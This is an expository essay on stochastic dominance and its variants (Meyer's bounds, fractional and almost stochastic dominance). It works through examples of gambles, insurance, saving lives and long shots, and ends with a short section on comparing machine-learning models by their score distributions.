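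In 1980, Kroll and Levy simulated samples of 5 to 100 observations from normal, lognormal and uniform distributions. According to Cochran, failures to detect first-order dominance became more common as the samples grew, whereas second- and third-order rankings became more accurate. Errors also tended to fall when the two options' returns were more strongly correlated, probably because both then tend to do badly in the same months.

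Second-order dominance is still sensitive to the worst outcome. It eliminates an option only if every risk-averse investor, however cautious, would agree, so it cannot eliminate an option whose worst payoff is higher than that of every other option. Sometimes this is the right result, as with life insurance, which often gives the best outcome when income is lowest, so a sufficiently cautious family has reason to buy it. But when a single unlucky observation is all that prevents one fund from dominating another, the rule keeps the second fund for no good reason.

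Small samples can also eliminate good options. Anaman and Boggess found in 1986 that samples of fewer than 100 observations gave incorrect rankings of marketing strategies in North Florida. Their screen, which used chosen ranges of risk attitudes, rejected strategies that local farmers used. Stein and Pfaffenberger had earlier concluded that there was no good test for dominance with small or moderate samples, and proposed a moratorium on testing until better methods were found. Statisticians, including Arnold and colleagues, have since developed formal tests, but counting the surviving options from raw sample curves does not account for sampling error.

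Even a long record may describe the wrong risk. On Arkansas cotton farms, county-wide yields understated the risk to individual farms because the farms did not all have bad seasons at the same time. Farmers' own estimates can also be wrong. In another study that Cochran cites, farmers generally overestimated their averages and underestimated their variances.

### Survivors nobody would choose, and rejects worth keeping

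An option can be undominated by any other single option even though no expected utility maximiser would choose it. One example is a gamble with a 0.3 chance of nothing, a 0.5 chance of 50 dollars and a 0.2 chance of 200 dollars, when the alternatives are the sure 50 dollars and the even chance of 0 or 200 dollars. Neither alternative dominates it, because the sure payment can't yield 200 dollars and the even chance is less likely than this gamble to yield at least 50.

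But tossing a fair coin to decide between the first two gives a 0.75 chance of at least 50 dollars and a 0.25 chance of 200, against 0.7 and 0.2 for the third option. The coin toss dominates the third option, so every agent with an increasing utility function must prefer at least one of the first two to it, though they may differ on which. *Convex* stochastic dominance uses such mixtures to eliminate more options, and Cochran points out that it does so without making incorrect rankings more likely. Counting the options left after pairwise comparisons therefore overstates how many a theory that requires expected utility maximisation would permit. The dominance-only rule still permits the third option unless the coin toss is also on offer.

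Screening investments one at a time can cause the opposite problem when investors can diversify, because it can remove an investment worth holding alongside others. Suppose one business earns 12 dollars in a sunny season and 2 in a rainy one, another earns 1 in a sunny season and 11 in a rainy one, and both seasons are equally likely. The first business dominates the second. But a mixture of half of each earns 6.50 dollars in either season, and the first business alone does not dominate that mixture. A cautious investor may well prefer the mixture, which would be unavailable if the screen had eliminated the second business.

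McCarl and Knight worked out when second-order dominance avoids this danger. If one option dominates another, it also dominates every mixture of the two, as long as the correlation between their returns is at least the first option's standard deviation divided by the second's. For example, if the dominant option has half the standard deviation of the other, the correlation must be at least one half. The two businesses don't meet this condition because their returns are perfectly negatively correlated.

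Background uncertainty might shrink the efficient sets further, so an investor who counts everything else they own could have far fewer permissible choices than screening returns alone would leave. But an investor's background is less independent than Methuselah's box, because their other shares, and perhaps their job, tend to do badly in the same years as the stock they are considering.

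## A sure payment against a gamble: ranking more pairs by limiting attitudes to risk

Dominance leaves two options unranked when some increasing utility functions favour one and others favour the other. We can rank more pairs by leaving out some of those functions. The second-order tests of stocks and farm strategies did this by excluding the utility functions of people who seek risk. Each such restriction needs a defence, because it excludes people whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

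### Fifty dollars, or an even chance of 0 or 90

First-order dominance doesn't rank a sure 50 dollars against an even chance of 0 or 90, because the gamble can pay more or less than 50. But the gamble pays only 45 dollars on average and carries more risk, so only someone who likes risk would take it.

Second-order dominance counts only utility functions that are increasing and *concave*, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. One option dominates another at second order if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under all of these functions, and higher under some. There is an equivalent test on the cumulative curves. If F is the first option's curve and G the second's, the first dominates when, for every payoff x,

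∫F(t)dt ≤ ∫G(t)dt, with both integrals running up to x,

and the inequality is strict for some x. The curves may cross, as long as the lead that the first option builds up at low payoffs is never used up at higher ones.

In the example, the gamble's curve is at 1/2 from 0 to 90 dollars, and the sure payment's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 50 dollars. The sure payment's curve is therefore lower by 1/2 over the first 50 dollars, which gives an area of 1/2 × 50 = 25 in its favor, and higher by 1/2 over the next 40, which gives an area of 1/2 × 40 = 20 against it. The two areas differ by 5, which is the difference between the means. A concave utility function gives lower dollars at least as much weight as higher ones, so the area of 25 must outweigh the area of 20.

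Another way to see this is with a *mean-preserving spread*, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards its tails without changing the mean. An even chance of 0 or 100 dollars is a mean-preserving spread of the sure 50, so no risk-averse agent prefers it, and an even chance of 0 or 90 is worse still. Moss's *Lecture IX Increasing Risk* gives the result behind this argument, due to Rothschild and Stiglitz. When two options have the same mean, every risk-averse agent finds the first at least as good as the second exactly when a series of such spreads turns the first into the second, or equivalently when the second has the same distribution as the first plus random noise.

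### An even chance of 10 or 120

If the gamble pays 10 or 120 dollars instead, its mean rises to 65. The sure 50 now gains a lead of only 20 between 10 and 50 dollars, then loses 35 between 50 and 120, so it doesn't dominate. The gamble doesn't dominate either, because its worst payoff is lower, and so second-order dominance doesn't rank the pair.

Risk-averse agents disagree about this pair. Economists often describe them with utility functions of the form x^(1−r)/(1−r), or the logarithm of x when r is 1. Here r is the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*. An agent with r = 0 ranks options by their mean payoff, and agents with a higher r are more cautious.

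| Coefficient r | Sure payment worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 dollars |
| 0.2 | 59.2 |
| 0.4 | 53.0 |
| 0.5 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 18.5 |

Preference switches from the gamble to the sure payment at a coefficient of about 0.495. If everyone concerned has a coefficient between 0 and 0.4, they all prefer the gamble, since even the most cautious of them values it at 53 dollars.

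This also works if the coefficient varies with the payoff. Relative risk aversion at a payoff x is −xu″(x)/u′(x), which measures how quickly the utility of extra money falls as x rises. Pratt proved in 1964 that if one agent is at least as risk-averse as a second at every payoff, the second values every gamble at least as highly as the first does. So anyone whose relative risk aversion never exceeds 0.4 values this gamble at 53 dollars or more, and anyone whose relative risk aversion never falls below 0.5 takes the sure 50 dollars.

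### Third order: which outcome should carry the risk?

*Third-order dominance*, which keeps only the concave utility functions whose third derivative is also non-negative, doesn't settle the choice between a sure 50 and the chance of 10 or 120. At higher orders, as Arnold and colleagues describe, each new derivative must have the opposite sign from the last. But *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) points out that under most popular orders, including these, an option can't dominate one with a higher mean. The sure 50 therefore can't dominate the gamble, and the gamble still can't dominate the sure 50 because its worst payoff is lower.

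Third-order dominance helps rank a different sort of pair. Meyer, Richardson and Schumann (2009), in *Stochastic efficiency analysis with risk aversion bounds*, give two options with the same mean and variance. X pays 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 or 4 with probability 1/4 each. Y pays 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, and 3 with probability 1/2. Both amount to an even chance of 1 or 3, with an extra risk of winning or losing 1 attached to the 3 in X and to the 1 in Y.

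Second-order dominance doesn't rank them, because X's accumulated lead changes sign. It is 1/4 at a payoff of 1, 0 at 2, −1/4 at 3 and 0 at 4. The third-order test accumulates this lead once more, and also requires the dominating option to have at least as high a mean. The new total is 1/4 at 2, 1/8 at 3 and 0 at 4. It is never negative, so X dominates.

*The reference interval in higher-order stochastic dominance* (2024) connects third-order dominance with *prudence*, which here means preferring to bear an unavoidable risk when things are otherwise going well. That seems reasonable for someone living on the payoffs, but it assumes more about the agent's tastes than risk aversion does, since an agent can be averse to every risk and still prefer Y.

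Higher orders of stochastic dominance are harder to interpret and to justify. From the fourth order up, whether one option dominates another can depend on the interval of payoffs the analyst treats as possible, even if neither option could produce the payoffs at the ends of that interval.

### Meyer's bounds

In 1977, Jack Meyer published a rule that limits how risk-averse or risk-seeking the agents can be. It usually works with *absolute* risk aversion, −u″/u′, and includes every utility function for which this stays between a chosen lower and upper bound. *Stochastic Dominance Notes* (McCarl, 1996) shows that Meyer's rule is first-order dominance when there are no bounds, and second-order dominance when the lower bound is zero and there is no upper bound.

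The upper bound on risk aversion deals with what McCarl calls low crossings, where a slightly lower worst payoff keeps an otherwise far better option from dominating at any order. The bound excludes the extremely cautious agents who would reject that option because of its worst payoff. In the case of 10 or 120 dollars, this bound alone is enough to rank the options, even if the class also includes risk-seekers.

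Meyer's method tests whether one option dominates another by finding the permitted agent least favourable to the first option. Raising risk aversion at some payoff level reduces the weight of everything above that level relative to everything below. So if the first option is ahead above that level, in utility terms, the least favourable agent has the highest permitted risk aversion at that level, and if it is behind, the lowest. The first option dominates if even this agent finds it at least as good as the second.

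For X and Y, Meyer and colleagues take bounds of 0.1 and 4 on the coefficient of risk aversion. Every agent with a constant coefficient in that range prefers X. But the agent least favourable to X has a coefficient of 0.1 below a payoff of 2.83 and 4 above it, and prefers Y. This agent hardly minds Y's extra risk around 1 but greatly dislikes X's extra risk around 3. The coefficient switches at 2.83 because, above that point, X's greater chance of reaching 4 exactly offsets its smaller chance of reaching 3, given how the agent weights them. Meyer's rule therefore leaves the pair unranked. A popular alternative, which agricultural economists had described as resting on the same assumptions, considers only constant coefficients and so eliminates Y. Meyer and colleagues object that this adds a strong assumption that its users may not have noticed.

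According to McCarl, the main practical difficulty has always been choosing the bounds. King and Robison tested a rule of this kind and found that too narrow a range produces rankings that the people concerned would reject. When the curves cross only once, the analyst can avoid choosing a range by reporting the break-even coefficient instead. A farmer who learns that the gamble is better for anyone with a coefficient below 0.495 still has to work out whether theirs is lower, but the analyst hasn't decided that for them.

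### Between first and second order

Moving from first- to second-order dominance excludes everyone who would ever take an unfavourable risk, including people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Müller, Scarsini and colleagues (2017), in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*, argue that people are mostly risk-averse but can't claim to dislike every risk. Someone who is 90 dollars short of a fare home, and has no other use for the money, may sensibly prefer an even chance of 90 dollars or nothing to a sure 50.

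Their rule has a parameter γ between 0 and 1, and it allows an increasing utility function only if its slope at any payoff is at least γ times its slope at any higher payoff. Setting γ = 0 allows every increasing function, which gives first-order dominance, and γ = 1 allows only concave ones, which gives second-order dominance. With γ = 0.8, an extra dollar can add at most 1.25 times as much utility at a high payoff as at a lower one.

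The test on the curves changes in the same way. At every payoff, the area an option has lost up to that point must be at most γ times the area it has gained. The sure 50 first gains 25 against the even chance of 0 or 90 and then loses 20, so it dominates once γ reaches 0.8. In *Further properties of fractional stochastic dominance*, Mao, Wu and Hu (2022) describe the same comparison as a transfer of probability. Replacing the gamble with the sure payment moves half the probability up from 0 to 50, which adds 25 dollars to the mean, and the other half down from 90 to 50, which subtracts 20. Everyone in the class for γ = 0.8 accepts losing 80 cents at the top for each dollar gained at the bottom.

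No value of γ ranks the sure 50 against the gamble that pays 10 or 120. Every class of utility functions between first and second order contains all the increasing concave functions, and some of these give the sure 50 a higher expected utility while others favor the gamble. The intermediate orders show how much risk-seeking is compatible with a second-order ranking, but they never rank a pair that second-order dominance does not rank.

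Other rules rank more pairs by putting a lower bound on risk aversion. Huang, Tzeng and Zhao (2020) bound absolute risk aversion, and *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (Xie, Sun and Zou, 2026) bounds relative risk aversion. Under the latter rule, the sure 50 dominates the gamble on 0 or 90 if no one's coefficient of relative risk aversion is below about −0.18. When the cumulative distribution curves cross once, only the most risk-seeking utility function in the class needs checking.

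Xie and colleagues wanted a rule for long-term investment that adds rankings gradually. An earlier rule ranked no more pairs than first-order dominance when its parameter was zero, and added all its further rankings as soon as the parameter rose above zero. They illustrate the new rule with two assets whose log returns are normally distributed. Asset A has a mean log return of 3 and a variance of 0.11, and asset B has a mean of 3.01 and a variance of 0.10. These figures are unrealistic, since they would multiply the investor's money about twentyfold each day, and serve only to show the arithmetic. Over any finite horizon, B dominates A under the new rule only if the class of investors excludes those with risk-aversion coefficients below −1. Those investors like risk enough that they may prefer A for its greater variance.

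The three kinds of bound overlap, so people's preferences may not show which to use. Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, suggest choosing among them by how their rankings respond to background risk. In one of their examples, a sure 2 does not dominate an even chance of 0 or 3 at γ = 3/8, because it gains 1 and then loses 1/2. If both options also receive an independent even chance of 0 or 1, the first option gains 3/4 and loses only 1/4, so it dominates.

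Under Huang, Tzeng and Zhao's bound, adding an independent risk never creates a ranking between options whose curves cross once, if payoffs stay within a bounded interval. A bound on relative risk aversion has the same property when the risk multiplies the payoffs, as an uncertain exchange rate does. The rule with γ preserves its rankings under both kinds of risk, which neither of these bounds does. No intermediate rule of the kind they consider can preserve both rankings and the absence of rankings under both kinds of risk. They also compared US value funds with the Dow Jones index from January 2014 to January 2024. Under each rule, a noticeable number of funds dominated the index only after a background risk was added or multiplied in.

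Other recent work makes the intermediate orders more flexible. *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (2023, revised 2025) lets the tolerance for risk-seeking vary with the payoff, which ranks some pairs that no fixed γ ranks. *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026) uses the orders to score how strongly one option dominates another. These scores depend more on means when the order is close to first and more on spread when it is close to second. They may be convenient for a committee, but two equal scores can rest on different assumptions about risk.

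### Payoffs with an order but no scale

First-order dominance depends only on the order of the payoffs, so squaring every payoff in the first example doesn't affect it, but squaring can change second-order dominance. The sure payment becomes 2,500 and the gamble pays 0 or 8,100, with a mean of 4,050. Because the gamble now has the higher mean, the sure payment no longer second-order dominates it.

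Dollars already have a natural scale, but a doctor comparing treatments may have to choose one. Suppose one treatment will certainly leave a patient able to walk with a stick, and another gives even chances of full recovery and of being bedridden. If the doctor scores walking with a stick at 50, full recovery at 90 and being bedridden at 0, the first treatment dominates at second order. If full recovery scores 120 instead, neither treatment dominates. Unless the doctor has a reason other than convenience for choosing 90, the first treatment ranks higher only because of an arbitrary choice of numbers.

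*A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance* (2023) defines a family of orders by rescaling the payoffs with a utility function and applying second-order dominance. Each order considers only people at least as risk-averse as someone with the chosen utility function. On a square-root scale, the sure 50 becomes 7.07 and the gamble becomes an even chance of 3.16 or 10.95, with a mean of 7.06. The sure payment now dominates because the new scale excludes everyone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 0.5.

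Bounds on relative risk aversion also need a meaningful zero. If the agent has 1,000 dollars in savings and adds them to the payoffs, the choice is between 1,050 dollars for certain and an even chance of 1,010 or 1,120, and the break-even coefficient rises from 0.495 to about 11. A range from 0 to 0.4 therefore means little unless we know what wealth it applies to. Bounds on absolute risk aversion don't need a meaningful zero, but they depend on the unit, so a bound stated per dollar has to change if the payoffs are in cents. The bound with γ doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, which seems a good reason to prefer it when differences between payoffs are meaningful but their zero and unit are arbitrary.

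### When the payoffs are lives

We usually expect people to be risk-averse about money because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. This reason doesn't apply to payoffs that already measure how good an outcome is, such as Tarsney's degrees of choiceworthiness. Someone who values each additional life equally has no such reason to prefer a sure rescue to a gamble that saves the same number of lives on average. Second-order dominance allows that person to be neutral about risk, but ruling out risk-seeking about lives takes a separate argument.

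Fairness may even favour risk-seeking. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that if a utility function over the number of deaths favours sharing risks equally, it must be risk-seeking. Suppose one policy kills one of two people for certain, and another gives each an independent one-half chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both, but the second policy has a 1/4 chance of no deaths and a 1/4 chance of two. An agent who prefers the second policy, and whose utility depends only on the number of deaths, must think that avoiding the first death is worth at least as much as avoiding the second. The second policy is a mean-preserving spread of the first, so second-order dominance ranks it lower, even though it seems fairer.

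Most people may not share this attitude when fairness is less obviously involved. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* compares the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with independent risks of 1/N each. With a thousand people, the independent risks leave about a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. A majority of the people studied appeared averse to catastrophe, which implies preferring the single certain death. This suggests that risk aversion about lives is common, but it can't show that the minority are irrational. A better reply to Keeney's argument is that fairness matters in itself and belongs in the description of the outcome. The payoff then includes fairness as well as the number of deaths, so anyone applying second-order dominance has to say how much fairness is worth in lives.

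If only lives count, second-order dominance rules out giving up a certain rescue of 1,000 people for a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001. Very little risk aversion is enough to rule this out. The certain rescue gains 990 expected lives and loses 0.01, so it dominates at any γ above about 0.00001. Even someone who thinks fairness sometimes justifies a gamble could accept a limit that loose.

Second-order dominance still allows a sufficiently cautious agent to choose a 0.51 chance of saving ten people over a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand. Ruling out that choice requires a limit on how cautious an agent may be. If saving nobody counts as zero, capping relative risk aversion at 0.99 is enough, but arguments against seeking risk don't support that cap.

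## A million dollars against one: tolerating small violations of dominance

Suppose someone can choose between 1 dollar for certain and a gamble that pays 1,000,000 dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Dominance doesn't rank these options at any order, because the gamble has the lower worst payoff and the sure dollar has the lower mean. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, expect that everyone in any sample of people would take the gamble. They propose a looser rule, *almost stochastic dominance*, which disregards a violation of dominance if it is small compared with the total difference between the options.

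The gamble is behind only on the first dollar, where it has a 0.99 chance of paying and the sure option has a chance of 1. That is a shortfall of 0.01 over a width of 1 dollar, so the area between the cumulative curves is 0.01. Over the remaining 999,999 dollars the gamble is ahead by 0.99, which gives an area of about 990,000. The *violation ratio*, ε, is the area on the wrong side divided by the whole area between the curves:

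ε = V / (V + W),

where V is the area over which an option is behind and W is the area over which it is ahead. For the gamble, ε is about 1 in 100 million.

The rule also needs a *tolerance*, the largest ratio it accepts. One option almost dominates another if its violation ratio is no higher than the tolerance. A ratio of 0 means ordinary dominance, and *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) treats the ratio as a measure of how far a pair is from it. Some of the earlier examples are much further from it than others:

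| Option with the higher mean | Alternative | Area behind | Area ahead | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 chance of 1,000,000 dollars | 1 dollar for certain | 0.01 | 989,999 | 0.00000001 |
| Saving 1,000 people for certain | 0.01 chance of saving 1,001 | 0.01 | 990 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 people | 0.51 chance of saving 10 | 0.1 | 495 | 0.0002 |
| Even chance of 0 or 200 dollars | 50 dollars for certain | 25 | 75 | 0.25 |
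| 0.1 chance of 1,500 happy years | 100 happy years for certain | 90 | 140 | 0.39 |

A tolerance of 0.001 would forbid both of the bad choices about saving lives without appealing to background uncertainty, and would still leave Methuselah free to choose. So far, the rule gives the answers most people would want.

### Limits on the slope of utility

Leshno and Levy prove that an option almost dominates another at tolerance ε if and only if it has at least as high an expected utility under every function in a restricted class. The class contains the increasing utility functions that satisfy

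u′(x) ≤ (1/ε − 1) × (the lowest slope of u anywhere), for every payoff x.

At a tolerance of 0.01, for example, an extra dollar can add at most 99 times as much utility at one payoff level as at another.

The hardest agent in this class to convince has a utility function with the steepest permitted slope wherever the option is behind and the shallowest wherever it is ahead. Even this agent accepts the option if (1/ε − 1) × V is no more than W, or equivalently if V / (V + W) is no more than ε.

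The class excludes, for example, someone who values money up to 1 dollar and doesn't care about any more. That person would take the sure dollar, since its expected utility is 1 and the gamble's is 0.99. Leshno and Levy don't deny that such people might exist, but they don't count them among "most" decision makers.

The parameter γ from the intermediate rules limits only how much steeper utility can get as payoffs rise. Almost dominance also limits how much flatter it can get, so it limits risk aversion as well as risk seeking. Once the tolerance ε reaches 4/11, it ranks the even chance of 10 or 120 dollars above the sure 50, which no value of γ can do. Chen and Huang (2022), in *Do Cryptocurrency Hedge Funds Outperform Stocks and Bonds for Most Investors?*, restate the limit in terms of absolute risk aversion. Almost dominance requires total risk aversion over any range of payoffs to lie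 between −ln(1/ε − 1) and ln(1/ε − 1), whereas Meyer's rule bounds risk aversion at each payoff.

The limit applies to the whole range of payoffs, so it is stricter than it looks when the range is wide. Logarithmic utility, a standard model of moderate caution, has an infinite slope at zero, so every tolerance excludes it if a payoff of zero is possible. Adding 1,000 dollars of savings to each payoff makes the slope finite, but the slope at a payoff of 0 is still 1,001 times the slope at a million, so any tolerance above about 0.001 excludes it.

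Leshno and Levy's main application is the common advice to hold more stocks when investing for longer. In their example, stocks return 12 per cent with probability 0.9 and 5 per cent otherwise, while bonds return 9 per cent with probability 0.6 and 7 per cent otherwise. Stocks never dominate, however long the horizon, because their worst possible run is always worse than that of bonds. But the violation ratio shrinks quickly. These returns imply a ratio of about 0.057 over one period and 0.006 over two. (Leshno and Levy's own table gives 0.095 and 0.063, falling to 0.00000054 after 50 periods.)

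The economist Paul Samuelson had objected to the advice, arguing that an investor with constant relative risk aversion makes the same choice at every horizon. Almost dominance doesn't refute this, since it only excludes some of these investors from the comparison. In this example the exclusion seems harmless, because only investors with a risk-aversion coefficient above about 87 would prefer the bonds.

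### Repairing the second-order version

Leshno and Levy also gave a version for risk-averse agents, which limits how much the curvature of utility, −u″, can vary. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) showed that the theorem behind this version is false, although the first-order theorem is correct.

In Tzeng and colleagues' counterexample, X pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, and Y pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. Under the 2002 definition, X has a violation ratio of 0.2, so everyone in the class for that tolerance should prefer X. But the class includes an agent whose curvature is 4 between payoffs of 2.5 and 4, and 1 everywhere else, and this agent's expected utility is 3/16 higher under Y. Tzeng and colleagues therefore measure the violation on the accumulated curves that second-order dominance uses,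 instead of on the cumulative curves. That raises X's ratio to 0.375 and makes the theorem true. They extend the corrected definition to higher orders in the same way.

Ordinary first-order dominance always implies second-order dominance, but the corrected almost versions lose this property, as Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013) prove in *Almost Stochastic Dominance and Moments*. For example, at a tolerance of 0.4, the even chance of 10 or 120 dollars almost dominates the sure 50 at first order. But if 120 dollars is the highest possible payoff, the gamble's corrected second-order ratio is 0.78, which exceeds the tolerance, so it fails the second-order test even though that test considers only risk-averse agents.

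Tsetlin, Winkler and colleagues (2015), in *Generalized Almost Stochastic Dominance*, observed that almost dominance "has not caught on in practice" and developed a more general version. Chen and Huang use a special case of it that keeps only the risk-averse members of the first-order class. This restores the hierarchy, because if everyone in the larger class accepts an option, everyone in the smaller class does too. The test is easy to apply. The dominating option must have at least as high a mean, and its largest accumulated shortfall can be at most ε/(1 − 2ε) times the difference in means.

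Other variants address narrower problems. *Tractable Almost Stochastic Dominance* (2012) replaces the 2002 rule with one that makes it computationally feasible to search for dominating portfolios. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* excludes extremely risk-averse utility functions, which earlier second-order versions included. *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* lets the tolerance vary with the payoff, so an analyst could account for the possibility that a dollar matters enormously to someone who has almost nothing.

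### How much violation people accept

Leshno and Levy suggested an experiment to find a realistic tolerance. The experimenter would show people two options, one of which narrowly fails to dominate the other, raise that option's best payoff step by step until, say, 95 per cent of them choose it, and calculate the violation ratio at that point.

Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch (2010), in *Economically relevant preferences for all observed epsilon*, used the choices of 400 subjects to identify which preferences occur in practice. Guo, Wong and Zhu describe the method as finding how much violation each subject would allow, then checking whether everyone in the group would allow a given violation. Chen and Huang report the resulting tolerance as 5.9 per cent. Levy and colleagues found that the size of the payoffs and the structure of the options hardly affected their results.

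In *Estimating the Critical Parameter in Almost Stochastic Dominance from Insurance Deductibles*, Huang, Kan and colleagues (2021) used 939,690 real choices of car theft insurance. A driver who pays more for a low deductible turns down a cheaper policy that would leave them better off unless the car is stolen. Suppose the cheaper policy saves 20 dollars but leaves the driver 180 dollars worse off after a theft, which has a 1 in 200 chance of happening. Its violation ratio is then 0.043, so a driver who refuses it must have a tolerance below 0.043. Huang and colleagues estimate that the tolerance can be at most 0.0014 to fit every policyholder who chose the low deductible, 0.0405 to fit 99 per cent of them, and 0.0732 to fit 95 per cent.

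A choice between a sure 50 dollars and a gamble with an even chance of a larger prize or nothing makes these figures easier to judge. The gamble almost dominates the sure 50 dollars once the prize reaches 50 dollars divided by the tolerance.

| Source of the tolerance | Tolerance | Greatest ratio between slopes | Prize at which the gamble almost dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-deductible policyholders | 0.0014 | 713 | 35,714 dollars |
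| 99 per cent of them | 0.0405 | 24 | 1,235 dollars |
| Laboratory subjects | 0.059 | 16 | 847 dollars |
| 95 per cent of policyholders | 0.0732 | 13 | 683 dollars |

The figure for 99 per cent of policyholders is nearly thirty times the figure for all of them, so the lower figure depends on a small minority. Some of these drivers may be unusually cautious, while others may have overestimated the risk of theft or misunderstood the policy. Their choices alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

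The laboratory figure is also doubtful for very large sums. A 0.15 chance of 100 million dollars has a violation ratio of about 0.054 against a sure million, which is within the tolerance of 5.9 per cent. The rule would require people to give up a certain million dollars for a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of paying nothing, and surely many would refuse. The finding that the size of the payoffs hardly matters can't be extended to amounts that would change a subject's life.

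Chen and Huang applied the measured thresholds of 4.05 and 7.32 per cent to hedge funds that invest in cryptocurrency and found that, for most risk-averse investors, these funds beat the S&P 500 over horizons from nine months to five years. Their data started with 77 cryptocurrency and blockchain funds, of which 31 had closed. Their filters, which included a minimum of 24 months of returns, left 23 funds, of which only three had closed. A low violation ratio does not correct for a sample that leaves out many of the failures.

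### Expected value and the long shot

The difference between the two areas, W − V, always equals the difference between the options' means, as it did for the sure 50 and the even chance of 0 or 90. An option's violation ratio is therefore below one half whenever its mean is higher. As the tolerance approaches one half, the permitted ratio between slopes approaches 1. In the limit, only straight-line utility functions remain, and the rule becomes expected value maximisation.

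Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost*, object to calling such rankings "almost" dominance, because a tiny difference in means is enough to produce one. They propose that users set a much lower limit in advance, such as 5 per cent.

A low tolerance works for ordinary gambles but does little to stop the rule from favoring long shots. Suppose one option pays 1 for certain and the other pays 10^52 with probability 10^-30. The long shot will almost certainly pay nothing, so its probability of paying at least a given amount is lower by nearly 1 for amounts up to 1, and V is about 1. For amounts between 1 and 10^52, its probability is higher by 10^-30, so W is about 10^22. The violation ratio is therefore about 10^-22, and with any higher tolerance the rule requires choosing the long shot.

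This ratio is far smaller than the one for the million-dollar gamble, so any fixed tolerance that requires taking that gamble also requires taking the long shot. A tolerance of 0.0002, just enough to require trying to save the thousand, would also require preferring a 10^-30 chance of creating 10^52 lives to saving up to about 2 × 10^18 people for certain. Under expected value maximisation, that figure would be 10^22, so almost dominance is only slightly less demanding.

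The reason is that, for small probabilities, the ratio depends almost entirely on how the long shot's expected payoff compares with the sure one. At the laboratory tolerance, the long shot is required once its expected payoff is about 16 times the sure one, however unlikely the prize. Tarsney's defence of declining long shots relies on a probability threshold that doesn't fall as the prize grows, and almost dominance has no such threshold. The St. Petersburg game, a game of ever-doubling prizes that Sempere discusses, raises the same problem. At any tolerance above zero, the game almost dominates a sure million if its list of prizes is long enough. A later variant, *Weighted Almost Stochastic Dominance*, is meant to address this puzzle.

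One response is to change the scale. If we replace each payoff x with the base-10 logarithm of 1 + x, the prize of 10^52 shrinks to 52 and the long shot's violation ratio rises to nearly 1, while the million-dollar gamble's ratio is still only 0.0005. But this difference between the gambles depends entirely on the choice of scale, which needs its own justification.

*Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) regards this sensitivity as a defect, because ordinary dominance is unaffected by any increasing rescaling of the payoffs and a good measure of violations should be too. The largest gap between the curves where dominance fails is one such measure. It is 0.01 for the million-dollar gamble and for trying to save the thousand, and almost 1 for the long shot, so a limit of 0.05 would separate the first two from the third. However, because this measure ignores the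 sizes of payoffs, the same limit would require someone to exchange a sure 1,000,000 dollars for a 0.99 chance of 1,000,001, even though the extra dollar isn't worth the risk.

### Who sets the tolerance?

Leshno and Levy say the tolerance is "determined subjectively". If the person making the choice sets the tolerance, it only summarises how much the slope of that person's own utility function varies, and nobody else has a reason to follow it.

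A financial adviser can use a measured tolerance to predict which funds clients will prefer. If 99 per cent of them would prefer one fund to another, the adviser has a good reason to leave the second off a short list, especially if the other clients can still ask for it. The prediction becomes less reliable the more the clients, or the sums involved, differ from those in the study.

A preference can be rare without being irrational, so a theory of rationality needs a stronger reason to rule it out. To condemn trying for the ten instead of the thousand, one would have to explain why a life saved at one level can't count nearly 5,000 times as much as a life saved at another. The obvious explanation is that all lives count equally. But that supports a ratio of exactly 1, rather than a limit of 5,000 or 16, and so leads to using expected value and accepting its long shots. Anyone who wants an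 intermediate tolerance must explain why some departure from equal weight is reasonable and a larger one isn't.

### Comparing machine-learning models

Researchers also use almost dominance to compare machine-learning models. Training a neural network involves random choices, so the same design produces a range of scores, and comparing only the best or average scores can mislead. In *Deep Dominance*, a 2019 paper on evaluating language-processing models, Dror, Shlomov and Reichart proposed comparing the whole distributions of scores. They count one model as better if its violation ratio is below one half. Their ratio squares the gap between the two models' scores at each percentile, so their test differs slightly from comparing means.

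*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applies almost first-order and almost second-order dominance to language models. Strict dominance would require one model to score at least as well at every percentile, which is hard to establish from a finite sample of outputs. The second-order test suits developers who worry most about a model's worst outputs, such as toxic ones, because it gives poor scores at least as much weight as good ones. But many benchmark scores have an order but no natural unit. Replacing such a score with its logarithm can change the violation ratio, and perhaps the winner, even though neither model's behavior has changed.

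## Adding one dollar to an unranked option: equal or incomparable

Unranked options can't always be equally good. Dominance doesn't rank a sure 50 dollars or a sure 51 dollars against an even chance of 0 or 200. If unranked options were equally good, 50 dollars would be as good as the gamble, and the gamble as good as 51 dollars, so by transitivity 50 dollars would be as good as 51, although 51 dominates 50. The same reasoning would make 1 dollar as good as 199, since dominance doesn't rank any sure payment between 0 and 200 against the gamble.

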